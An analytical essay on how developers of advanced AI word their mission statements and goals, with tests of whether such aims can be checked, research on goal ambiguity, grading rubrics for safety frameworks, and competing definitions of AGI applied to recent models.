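# What a usable statement of aims for developers of advanced AI should specify

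## What AI developers say they are trying to do

A developer's statement of aims is everything it publishes about what it is trying to achieve and within what limits. For companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the part most people see is the mission statement, one or two sentences giving the company's overall purpose. The rest is in corporate charters, blog posts, safety policies and job advertisements, and since 2026 also in the prospectuses that SpaceX and Anthropic wrote for investors.

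Several of these companies are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, reports a common view that AGI must do so at all tasks, and that "superintelligence" means AI that goes far beyond human performance. A company that expects to build such a system and says publicly that everyone will gain from it is making a claim about billions of people who have no dealings with it. Whether anyone could later show that claim to be true or false depends a good deal on its wording.

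### Seven mission statements

The best-known wording is from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), gave the mission as "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity". *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) repeated it on 8 June, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation uses the same sentence with AGI spelled out. OpenAI worded its mission differently in earlier years. "Ensure" is a strong verb for an aim that covers all of humanity. Altman also concedes in the April text, surely rightly, that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, so OpenAI is promising more than he thinks it can deliver by itself.

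Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two versions of its aim. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives its legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. On its website the same day, Anthropic (2026) described itself as dedicated to securing AI's benefits "and mitigating its risks". Mitigating risk is one of two stated aims in the website version, but the legal purpose only implies it through the word "responsible".

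Google DeepMind has the shortest of the mission statements that mention humanity, which is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" (*Finding humour in AI*). Microsoft AI's mission is longer. Suleyman (2025), who runs the division, wrote in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* on 6 November 2025 that it is to build "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control" and to have real-world impact. None of the other six developers includes human control in its mission. Safety and capability can conflict, since the most capable system a team could build may not be the safest, but Suleyman's longer essay puts avoiding harm first and accelerating second.

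Safe Superintelligence, a much smaller company, has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It was founded in 2024 and is led by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Because the goal is to build something, the company could in principle achieve it, though people would first have to agree on what "safe" and "superintelligence" mean.

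Meta's mission is to "build the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible", according to its *Company info* page. This statement does not mention AI. The company's aims in AI appear in *The Future is for Everyone*, a long letter by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dated 10 August 2026, which describes a plan to deliver superintelligence to everyone. Zuckerberg writes there that Meta's mission has focused since its founding on putting power in people's hands, though the mission statement does not contain the word "power". The letter uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times, by the count in PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*.

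SpaceXAI has the opposite problem, with too many missions. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as xAI, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in February 2026, according to Quartz. The best-known version of its mission is the headline on its *Understand the Universe* page. Further down, the same page describes the mission as building AI tools that help researchers solve hard problems, and then as helping humanity understand the world better. A job advertisement from June, SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), gives a fourth version, which is to create AI systems that "can accurately understand the universe" and aid humanity in seeking knowledge. These are different projects. An AI system that understood the universe but could not explain it to anyone would satisfy the first half of the advertisement without improving humanity's understanding. SpaceX also has its own mission, which includes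 making life "multiplanetary", as quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*.

### One sentence about improving humanity

Anthropic's legal purpose used to be worded more ambitiously. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit that its directors must weigh along with profit. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained copies of Anthropic's certificates from the state of Delaware, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared them. In the earliest, from 2021, Anthropic's purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 replaces those words with "the long term benefit of humanity".

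So the 2021 sentence no longer binds anyone. It is still a good example of an aim to change humanity itself, and it is short enough to analyze in detail.

The certificate lists technological, social and cultural improvement as aims, but it gives no scale for measuring improvement and doesn't rank the three kinds. Suppose a translation system lets the speakers of a small language study and work in English, and within a generation their children stop speaking the small language. That is a technological improvement and probably a social one, but many of the grandparents would call it a cultural loss. Without a ranking, the company could count the result as either a success or a failure.

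"Humanity" also leaves open who has to gain, since humanity as a whole can be better off while many of its members are worse off. Google DeepMind's "about" page describes working to ensure that AI "benefits everyone". Taken literally, this is a far harder test, because it fails if even one person loses out. The 2021 wording is compatible with both readings. It also does not specify whether people not yet born count, which matters a great deal if the changes are large and lasting.

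The statement gives no date, so a company that had improved nothing by 2030 could say it needed longer, and say the same in 2040. The later phrase "long term" makes that reply even easier.

The certificate addresses risk only through the word "responsibly". Anthropic now warns investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers handle it badly. The certificate doesn't specify whether accepting a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe would be responsible if the expected improvement were large enough. Someone who would take that gamble would run a very different company from someone who would refuse it, but both could sign the 2021 sentence in good faith.

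*Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026), a Reuters Breakingviews commentary published in Greek, says that judging what is good for humanity falls largely to Anthropic's founders, who are human and make mistakes. Neither the 2021 purpose clause nor the one that replaced it names anyone else to make that judgment.

Anthropic's revision made one of these problems worse by removing the words "cultural, social and technological". They were vague, but they were the only words that indicated what sort of improvement to look for.

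### Missions, goals, commitments and constraints

A broad mission statement can still be useful. It only has to give the overall purpose, and nobody can fit a workable plan into twenty words. It becomes a problem when the developer has nothing more definite to go with it, or when readers mistake it for a plan. Google DeepMind's "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" is only a mission statement.

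An operational goal describes a result precisely enough that people can plan for it and later tell whether they reached it. For example, SpaceXAI aims to equip Colossus, its computing centre in Memphis, with 1 million GPUs (the chips that train AI models) by 2026. The deadline is slightly ambiguous, since it could mean the start or the end of the year, but an inspector could count the GPUs. Meta also has an operational goal, which is to put back more water than it uses in the watersheds where it operates by 2030.

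Chips and water are easy to count. When developers turn to what AI will do for people, the numbers and dates get scarce. Altman and Pachocki list three "main goals" for OpenAI:

- to build an automated AI researcher;
- to accelerate the economy while seeing that the gains are widely shared;
- to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

Only the automated researcher has a date attached. OpenAI reports an internal belief that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of its research. Two people with full access to OpenAI's records in March 2028 could still disagree about whether the fraction was significant, and because of the "may", no outcome could prove the prediction wrong. The goal of a personal AGI for "everyone on Earth" gives a number that could be checked, but only if it also had a year and an agreed definition of AGI.

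A commitment is a promise to do something or to refrain from it. Unlike achieving a goal, keeping a commitment is mostly within the developer's own power. For example, Altman writes that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. OpenAI can keep or break that promise regardless of whether AGI benefits anyone. Outsiders can partly check whether OpenAI keeps it by comparing the published principles from year to year and looking for an explanation of any changes.

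A constraint limits how the developer may pursue its aim, even when crossing the limit would help. Safe Superintelligence plans to advance its systems' abilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Under this constraint, the company could not let safety fall behind even to reach superintelligence a year sooner. The company does not explain how to measure whether safety is ahead. Larger developers usually set out their constraints in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under such a framework, the developer tests whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and must apply stronger protections if it can.

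The companies' labels are a poor guide to these differences. For example, Altman and Pachocki call building AI "in service of humanity" their "first commitment", but it is in substance a second mission statement, because it is hard to name anything it would require OpenAI to do or not do.

### What the texts are for

A statement of aims has several sets of readers who want different things from it, starting with staff. SpaceXAI's *Build AI that advances humanity* tells recruits that they would be joining people "on a mission to understand the universe", which probably attracts those who like the idea. Anthropic's values page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, tells employees that the company strives for decisions that maximise good outcomes for humanity in the long run. That gives little help to an engineer who has to choose between fixing a safety test and finishing a product. Staff need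 operational goals and constraints, with some indication of which should take priority when they conflict.

The public wants to know how AI developers are progressing, and Anthropic has begun to address this in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). In it, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, promises a report every year and writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The report breaks the charter's "long-term benefit of humanity" into five "pillars", among them that the technical problems of AI safety are solved and that everyone shares in AI's benefits. These pillars are more specific than the charter, but Anthropic chose them itself and assesses its own work against them.

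Directors read the text for what it requires and allows them to do, and for this purpose it is deliberately broad. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its public benefit purpose gives the board legal latitude to weigh competing considerations. The best argument for loose wording is that a narrow purpose would restrict directors in a field where last year's plan may be obsolete. Altman makes a version of this argument when he imagines periods in which OpenAI would have to give users less freedom for the sake of society's resilience. The legal form matters as much as the wording, and a company can give it up. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, according to Quartz.

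Courts and regulators need aims that a company can be shown to have breached. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, published by Boston 25 News, Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 IPO prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding. Anthropic's purpose is formally binding, but experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. A duty is difficult to enforce when the company bound by it also chooses how to measure compliance.

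The prospectus shows how much these uses can differ within one document. A Los Angeles Times columnist counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in its 318 pages (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Anthropic also tells investors there that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve that purpose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes the same tension, writing that Anthropic wants to claim a big mission and also to sound like a normal company. Any securities lawyer would insist on the disclaimer, since shareholders can sue over promises that fail. But it doesn't help the public recognise failure, or help a director decide what to do when, as Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, "the question of public benefit becomes costly". Directors could then cite the long-term benefit of humanity to justify either slowing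 a product down or shipping it.

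## How to test whether an aim can be checked

If directors can cite the same purpose for shipping a product and for holding it back, nobody can use that purpose to judge their decision afterwards. Readers can check for this weakness in advance by imagining different ways the future might go and asking whether the developer would have met its aim in each. An aim is checkable when independent readers with the same evidence would agree on whether the developer had met it.

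Seven questions help to find out why readers disagree. The easiest way to see how the questions work is to use them to repair a bad sentence, such as the invented aim "AI will be available to everyone".

1. Who acts? Nobody does in this sentence, so a developer could claim success because a competitor gave its models away. The repair is to write "our company".
2. What result? "Available" could mean legal, affordable or free. Suppose the company means an hour of free use a day.
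3. By when, or on what event? Without a date the company can always ask for more time. An event also works, provided that outsiders can tell when it has happened.
4. Measured how? The company could count the countries where an adult can open a free account. (Choosing a good measure is much harder than naming one.)
5. On whose evidence? The company's own records and an outsider's attempts to open accounts might give different counts.
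6. Judged by whom? If the company judges itself, it will decide all the close cases.
7. What follows a miss? It could be a published explanation, a financial penalty or a halt to some activity. If the answer is "nothing", managers have little reason to worry about missing.

The revised aim might read: "By 31 December 2028, our company will let any adult in at least 150 countries use its best public model free for an hour a day. An outside auditor will try to open an account in every country and publish how many attempts succeeded. If fewer than 150 did, our executives will forgo that year's bonuses." This is duller than the original and covers much less, but a reader in 2029 could tell whether the company had met it.

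Drafters easily forget to specify what evidence would show that an aim has been met and who would judge it, because an aim can sound complete without these details. Anthropic's five "pillars", for example, describe results but leave Anthropic to judge whether they have been achieved.

### Vague goals in US federal agencies

Scholars of public administration have worried about vague goals for decades, because few government agencies have a profit figure to show whether they are succeeding. An AI company does have one, but profit doesn't measure benefit to humanity, so on that aim the company is in much the same position as an agency. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal Ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, developed measures of four kinds of goal ambiguity, by which they mean the leeway that a goal leaves for interpretation:

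- Mission comprehension ambiguity is leeway in understanding and explaining the mission. They measured it with the Gunning Fog Index, a readability formula that gives higher scores to long sentences and long words.
- Directive ambiguity is leeway in turning the mission into instructions. They divided the number of pages of rules an agency had issued by the number of pages of law it administered, on the theory that vague laws need more rules to fill them in.
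- Evaluative ambiguity is leeway in judging progress. They took the agency's performance indicators and worked out what share were subjective, or counted work done rather than results.
- Priority ambiguity is leeway in deciding which goals come first. They combined the number of long-term goals with the number of annual targets.

Some of these measures are cruder than the definitions. "We will do good" scores 1.6 on the Fog Index, which indicates very clear writing, but the sentence commits nobody to anything. The priority measure is a count of goals and does not show whether the agency ranked them.

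The evaluative measure comes closest to testing whether an aim can be checked, and different coders applied it consistently. In *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, Lee (2006) reports that a second coder independently classified the indicators of 20 agencies and produced scores that correlated at 0.91 with the originals. A third coder's scores correlated at 0.97. So careful readers can agree on how vague a goal is, even if it is too vague for them to agree on whether the agency had met it.

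In a companion study, Chun and Rainey compared the four measures with federal employees' views of their agencies' performance. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity scored lower on all four aspects studied: managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. Priority ambiguity was associated with lower scores only for managerial effectiveness. By contrast, agencies with more mission comprehension ambiguity, meaning their missions were harder to understand, scored higher on managerial effectiveness and customer service.

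These are correlations with employees' opinions, and something else, such as politics, could cause both the vague goals and the poor ratings. Lee studied 115 agencies and found more evaluative and priority ambiguity in those that attracted more attention from Congress, the president and the media.

Jung's *Extending the theory of goal ambiguity to programs* examined individual federal programmes using ratings from the White House budget office. Programmes with vaguer targets, dates and evaluations tended to get lower ratings. But the test is partly circular, because the budget office's questionnaire gave credit for specific long-term and annual goals. Jeong and Song's *Navigating ambiguity in crisis* (2025) still treats the negative link between ambiguity and performance in public bodies as established. It seems fair to accept the link but remain unsure how much of it is causal.

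### Two readers and ten outcomes

A simple statistic can measure how much readers agree. In an invented example, two readers get the same ten imagined outcomes and mark the aim "met" or "not met" for each.

Counting agreements makes a vague aim look better than it is, because two people tossing coins would agree on about five outcomes out of ten. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

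Kappa is 1 when the readers agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The example assumes that one reader marks exactly half the outcomes "met", which makes chance agreement 0.5.

The readers begin with the free-access aim. The verdict is easy when the auditor opens accounts in 163 countries, and also when the auditor manages only 149. They disagree only about the outcome in which the auditor opens accounts in 152 countries but the service is down for most of December. They agree on the other nine outcomes, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

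Next they try "AGI benefits all of humanity". In one outcome, AI cures malaria and doubles average incomes, but a tenth of the world's workers never find another job. One reader marks the aim "met" because humanity is far better off, while the other marks it "not met" because of the word "all". They split on three more outcomes for similar reasons, which leaves six agreements and a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. After correcting for chance, this aim has only a quarter as much agreement as the free-access aim, although the raw counts are six and nine.

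With only ten outcomes, one changed verdict moves kappa by 0.2, so a serious test would need several dozen. A company that tries its aim only on utopias and disasters will find that everyone agrees. Kappa can also be low even when readers mostly agree, if nearly every outcome gets the same verdict. For example, if two readers each mark nine of ten outcomes "met" but pick different failures, they agree on eight. Chance agreement is then 0.82, so kappa is slightly below zero. The best test uses outcomes near the borderline, with about half on each side.

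In 2023, the White House began collecting voluntary commitments on AI from companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on public evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%), which the paper calls "substantial agreement". But the companies passed 53% of the indicators on average, so the two would probably have agreed on close to 50% by chance. That would make kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, about 0.51, or roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

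Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and some to uneven company documentation. One indicator was whether a company takes steps to protect children. They gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, but another reader could reasonably have refused it because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

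### Whether the aim is worth checking

An aim can be easy to check even if meeting it would benefit nobody. For example, a company could promise to publish a blog post containing the word "humanity" every March. Any two readers would agree on whether it had kept the promise, so kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, would be 1.

The White House commitments produced milder cases of the same thing. The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because several made no audio or image models and passed without doing anything. All 16 companies passed the indicator on reporting what their models can do, which they had commercial reasons to report anyway.

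A drafter therefore also needs a way to judge whether meeting the aim would achieve anything. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, provide a ready-made set of criteria for safety frameworks, and much of it would suit other aims. It has seven criteria:

| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
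| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the staff responsible have enough resources and autonomy? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
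| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework and its use? |

Twenty-one indicators define the criteria, and graders give each criterion a grade from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The seven questions mostly concern transparency, compliance and external scrutiny. The blog-post promise would fail on credibility. For that criterion, graders look for a causal path from the commitment to lower risk, evidence that the path is real, and experts who find it believable.

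Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. Independent experts, ideally more than 20, could fill in a survey. In a Delphi study, experts would grade the framework, see one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them and then revise their grades. An auditor with access to confidential documents and staff could also apply the rubric. The auditor could see much better whether the company follows its own rules, but would depend on the company's cooperation.

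The paper acknowledges that its rubric has limitations. The criteria are hard to measure objectively and the middle grades are hard to tell apart, so graders may disagree about a framework for the same reasons that readers disagree about a mission. The criteria are also unweighted, even though a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise for As elsewhere. A footnote suggests multiplying the score for each of the three categories by a weight, then multiplying the results together. A single very low score would then pull the total down sharply, but the weights would not affect the ranking unless they were used as exponents, because they would change every framework's total by the same factor.

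SaferAI, a research organisation, has since published a much more detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria and gives reasons for each score. The median total was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a policy version it replaced in February 2026. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have improved a great deal by copying one another.

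Under this scheme, "we may consider" scores lower than "we will", and removing a number can also lower the score. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version refers only to "historical rates", which gives readers no figure or definite period for comparison. But Stelling and colleagues generally score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

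The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. In the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies, and the best grade for a safety framework was Anthropic's B−. The index urges several companies to make their thresholds measurable, but the institute publishes only the average of the experts' grades, so outsiders can't calculate how far the experts agreed.

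### OpenAI's mission and two of its principles

OpenAI's April 2026 text lists five principles under its mission. Under "Democratization", Altman writes that OpenAI will resist AI's potential to concentrate power. He adds that OpenAI needs to ensure key decisions about AI go through democratic, egalitarian processes and are "not just made by AI labs". Under "Adaptability", OpenAI promises to be open about changes to the principles. The table applies the seven questions only to the April text.

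| Question | Mission | Democratization | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | OpenAI | OpenAI, with unnamed democratic bodies | OpenAI |
| What result? | Benefit to all of humanity | Less concentrated power; key decisions not left to AI labs | An explanation of each change |
| By when, or on what event? | Not stated | Not stated | When a principle changes, with no deadline |
| Measured how? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but readers can compare versions |
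| On whose evidence? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but the texts are public |
| Judged by whom? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What follows a miss? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The mission has an actor and a result, but "benefits" also needs a comparison. People in 2040 might be better off than people today and still worse off than they would have been if nobody had built AGI. Nobody can observe that second world, so readers would have to argue about an estimate. The mission also gives no time for the verdict. Someone who judged it a year after AGI arrived could reach the opposite conclusion from someone who waited for fifty. (Courts have their own test for company claims that are too vague to be false.)

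The words "not just" in the Democratization principle can be read in very different ways. If OpenAI polled a thousand users about one setting in ChatGPT, it could say that AI labs had not made the decision alone. A stricter reader might expect a parliament to approve every major release. It is also unclear whether "key decisions" include when to train a larger model, which may be the most important decision OpenAI makes. To answer the seven questions, OpenAI would have to name the decisions it is prepared to give up and the body that would take them over, which is a choice about power that better drafting can't settle.

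Adaptability comes closest to passing the test, because its duty begins with an event that outsiders can often see. However, OpenAI could change which principles take priority without changing their wording. Altman's example of updating a position is trading some empowerment for more resilience, which suggests that he would count this as a change, but the promise should say so explicitly. A better version would be: "Within 30 days of changing these principles or their order of priority, we will publish the old and new versions with our reasons." OpenAI could still abolish Democratization without breaking this promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons on time.

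### The case for leaving aims vague

Altman defends adaptability on the grounds that the future is very unpredictable. He gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI was once nervous about releasing. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.) He now calls that worry misplaced. If OpenAI had turned it into a permanent rule, the rule would have remained after the reason for it had gone. People who write precise aims for a new technology will fail to foresee many cases, and staff may then follow the wording when they should use their judgement. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help a company learn, but they think it works badly for holding the company to account.

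Eisenberg, a scholar of organisational communication, made the classic defence of vagueness in 1984. He argued that clarity is not a sensible standard for judging whether an organisation is effective. In his account, "strategic ambiguity" is useful because it lets people with different views unite behind the same words, makes change easier, and preserves the standing of those who already have it.

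The first of these benefits probably matters a good deal to an AI developer. A researcher who wants to cure diseases and one who mainly fears a catastrophe can both work for the benefit of humanity. If the company had to rank those aims in its mission statement, it might lose one of the researchers. The second benefit is the same one Altman wants from adaptability.

But the third is a strange thing for the public to want from a company that may become very powerful. The Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication* summarises a 1996 case study by A. Markham of a small design company whose managers communicated ambiguously. It raises the objection that employees may not feel free to offer their own interpretation when their managers have power over them. Outsiders have even less say over what an AI company's mission means. Ambiguous statements are also easier to deny, as *They are always ambiguous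 when they don't know* (2023) points out. *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, a long-running study of a business school, describes people using vague appeals to common values both to invite participation and to protect particular interests. A reader of a mission statement usually can't tell which of these purposes a vague appeal serves.

A developer can get most of the benefits Eisenberg describes by keeping its purpose broad and setting precise goals under it. The purpose unites the staff, and the goals give outsiders something to check. Chun and Rainey's results loosely support this arrangement, since the agencies that did worse had vague directions and indicators rather than hard-to-read mission statements. The support is only loose because the Fog Index, used to score the missions, measures how difficult the prose is and not how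 broad the purpose is.

Precise goals will still go out of date, but a company can change them openly. If OpenAI had promised in writing to withhold GPT-2's weights, it could have withdrawn the promise later and explained what it had learned. If a company promises only to benefit humanity, it can change its mind just as much without outsiders noticing.

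## Defining the key terms and the scope

An aim can name an actor, a date and a judge and still be uncheckable because of one word, such as "AGI" in OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. People can ask whether AGI benefits everyone only once it exists. Until then, the mission has nothing to apply to, and OpenAI can't have failed. Sam Altman doesn't expect people to agree on when that point is reached. In a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he said they would "probably not agree on the month or even the year" of AGI's arrival.

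### Competing definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could be measured by tasks or by wages. If AI outperformed people at 60% of all work tasks, but those tasks accounted for only 40% of all wages, it would meet the definition by the first measure but not the second. The Charter also leaves open whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, and whether physical work counts. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as covering "cognitive tasks" that a system performs "as well or better than a human". This version is much easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and requires only that the system match a human.

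OpenAI and Microsoft needed a firmer definition of AGI because, for years, their partnership included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through the companies' public statements and press reports. According to documents seen by The Information, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. When this was reported, OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

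The reported wording requires only the ability to generate profits, so somebody has to estimate that ability rather than count actual profits. The estimate would also depend on the market. If a competitor gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's model might no longer qualify as AGI, even though it had not got worse.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights and the companies' revenue-sharing agreement were to last only until AGI was reached, so OpenAI could have gained from declaring it early.

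The arrangement lasted six months in that form. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is more cautious, because the companies have not said whether the panel still has any function. Either way, a calendar date now determines when the payments end, as the arrival of AGI used to.

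Researchers at Google DeepMind tried grading AI systems instead of drawing a single line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, proposed five levels of performance:

- "Emerging" systems match an unskilled person or do somewhat better.
- "Competent" systems match at least the median skilled adult.
- "Expert" systems reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- "Virtuoso" systems reach the 99th percentile.
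- "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone.

Under Morris and colleagues' scheme, an AI is rated at a level as a general system only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. They rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" and thought OpenAI's Charter definition best matched "Virtuoso AGI", three levels higher. Their scheme treats every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division and proposed five degrees of generality.

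The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. The 2023 levels compare AI with adults who have the relevant skill. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a newer Google DeepMind framework, proposes comparing it with a demographically representative sample of adults on ten cognitive abilities. A system that wrote clumsy Finnish would beat almost everyone in a representative sample of Americans, but it might be worse than most Finnish speakers.

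*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. The paper defines AGI as a system with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the score. A system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling a conversation from the day before.

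*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because at least one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile. The objection affects claims about progress more than the decision about whether a system counts as AGI, because a system can reach 100% only with full scores in all ten abilities.

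### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI itself did not call the model AGI, as Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* points out.

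The table applies each definition to Astra. The test scores are OpenAI's own figures, as reported by Live Science.

| Definition | Public evidence | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business tasks | Probably not |
| Reported $100 billion test | No published estimate of the profits it could generate | Can't tell |
| Declaration by OpenAI, verified by a panel | OpenAI has not declared it AGI | No |
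| Google DeepMind's levels | 98% on a set of expert-level mathematics problems, but no standard test for the levels | Yes for "Emerging AGI"; unclear for "Competent AGI" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No published score for this model | Can't tell |

The answer is a clear yes only under Google DeepMind's levels, and under those it was also yes for ChatGPT in 2023. The "probably not" is a judgement, since AutomationBench covers a small part of the economy and the score doesn't compare Astra with human workers. The "can't tell" for the last definition could be resolved fairly easily, because Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tasks so that anyone could grade a system, but their project page still shows scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

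Aguilera Briones found a similar split using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim that AI systems were already AGI could hold under a definition based on task performance, but it failed under definitions based on human psychology or on learning new skills. The result was unclear under the economic definition. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so whether other readers would agree is unknown.

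These differences affect when the public can start judging OpenAI against its mission. Under the loosest reading, people could have been doing so for three years, but under the strictest, OpenAI has not yet built anything to which the mission applies.

### Three ways to settle a term

A drafter can define a disputed term, name a test for it, or name a person or panel to decide.

A definition tells readers what the company means by a term, but it tends to shift disagreement to the words in the definition, such as "most" or "well-educated" in a definition of AGI. The drafter can't define every word, so it makes sense to concentrate on those that would decide a borderline case. For AGI, these are usually the words that specify the tasks, the people used for comparison and the share of tasks on which the system must match them.

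A test score may not mean what people expected. In the spring of 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8% by July and that people reliably score above 90%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

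That score came from a run with special software around the model. With the test's standard software, Astra scored 62.7%. If a company had promised to act once its model passed 90%, whether the promise applied would have depended on the company's choice of software. The foundation called Astra the best model it had ever tested but declined to call it AGI, because closed puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

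Companies can also train models on questions like those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase the questions, and they define each ability by task so that graders can always use the best tests available. This makes their definition less likely to become outdated, but two graders may give the same model different scores. A drafter who prefers one named test should specify the version, the software and who runs it, and should expect to replace it soon.

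A panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its aim. But outsiders can't predict what the panel will decide, and whoever appoints it can influence the decision. The people most eager to announce AGI often have something to sell. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares when it welcomed people to "the AGI era".

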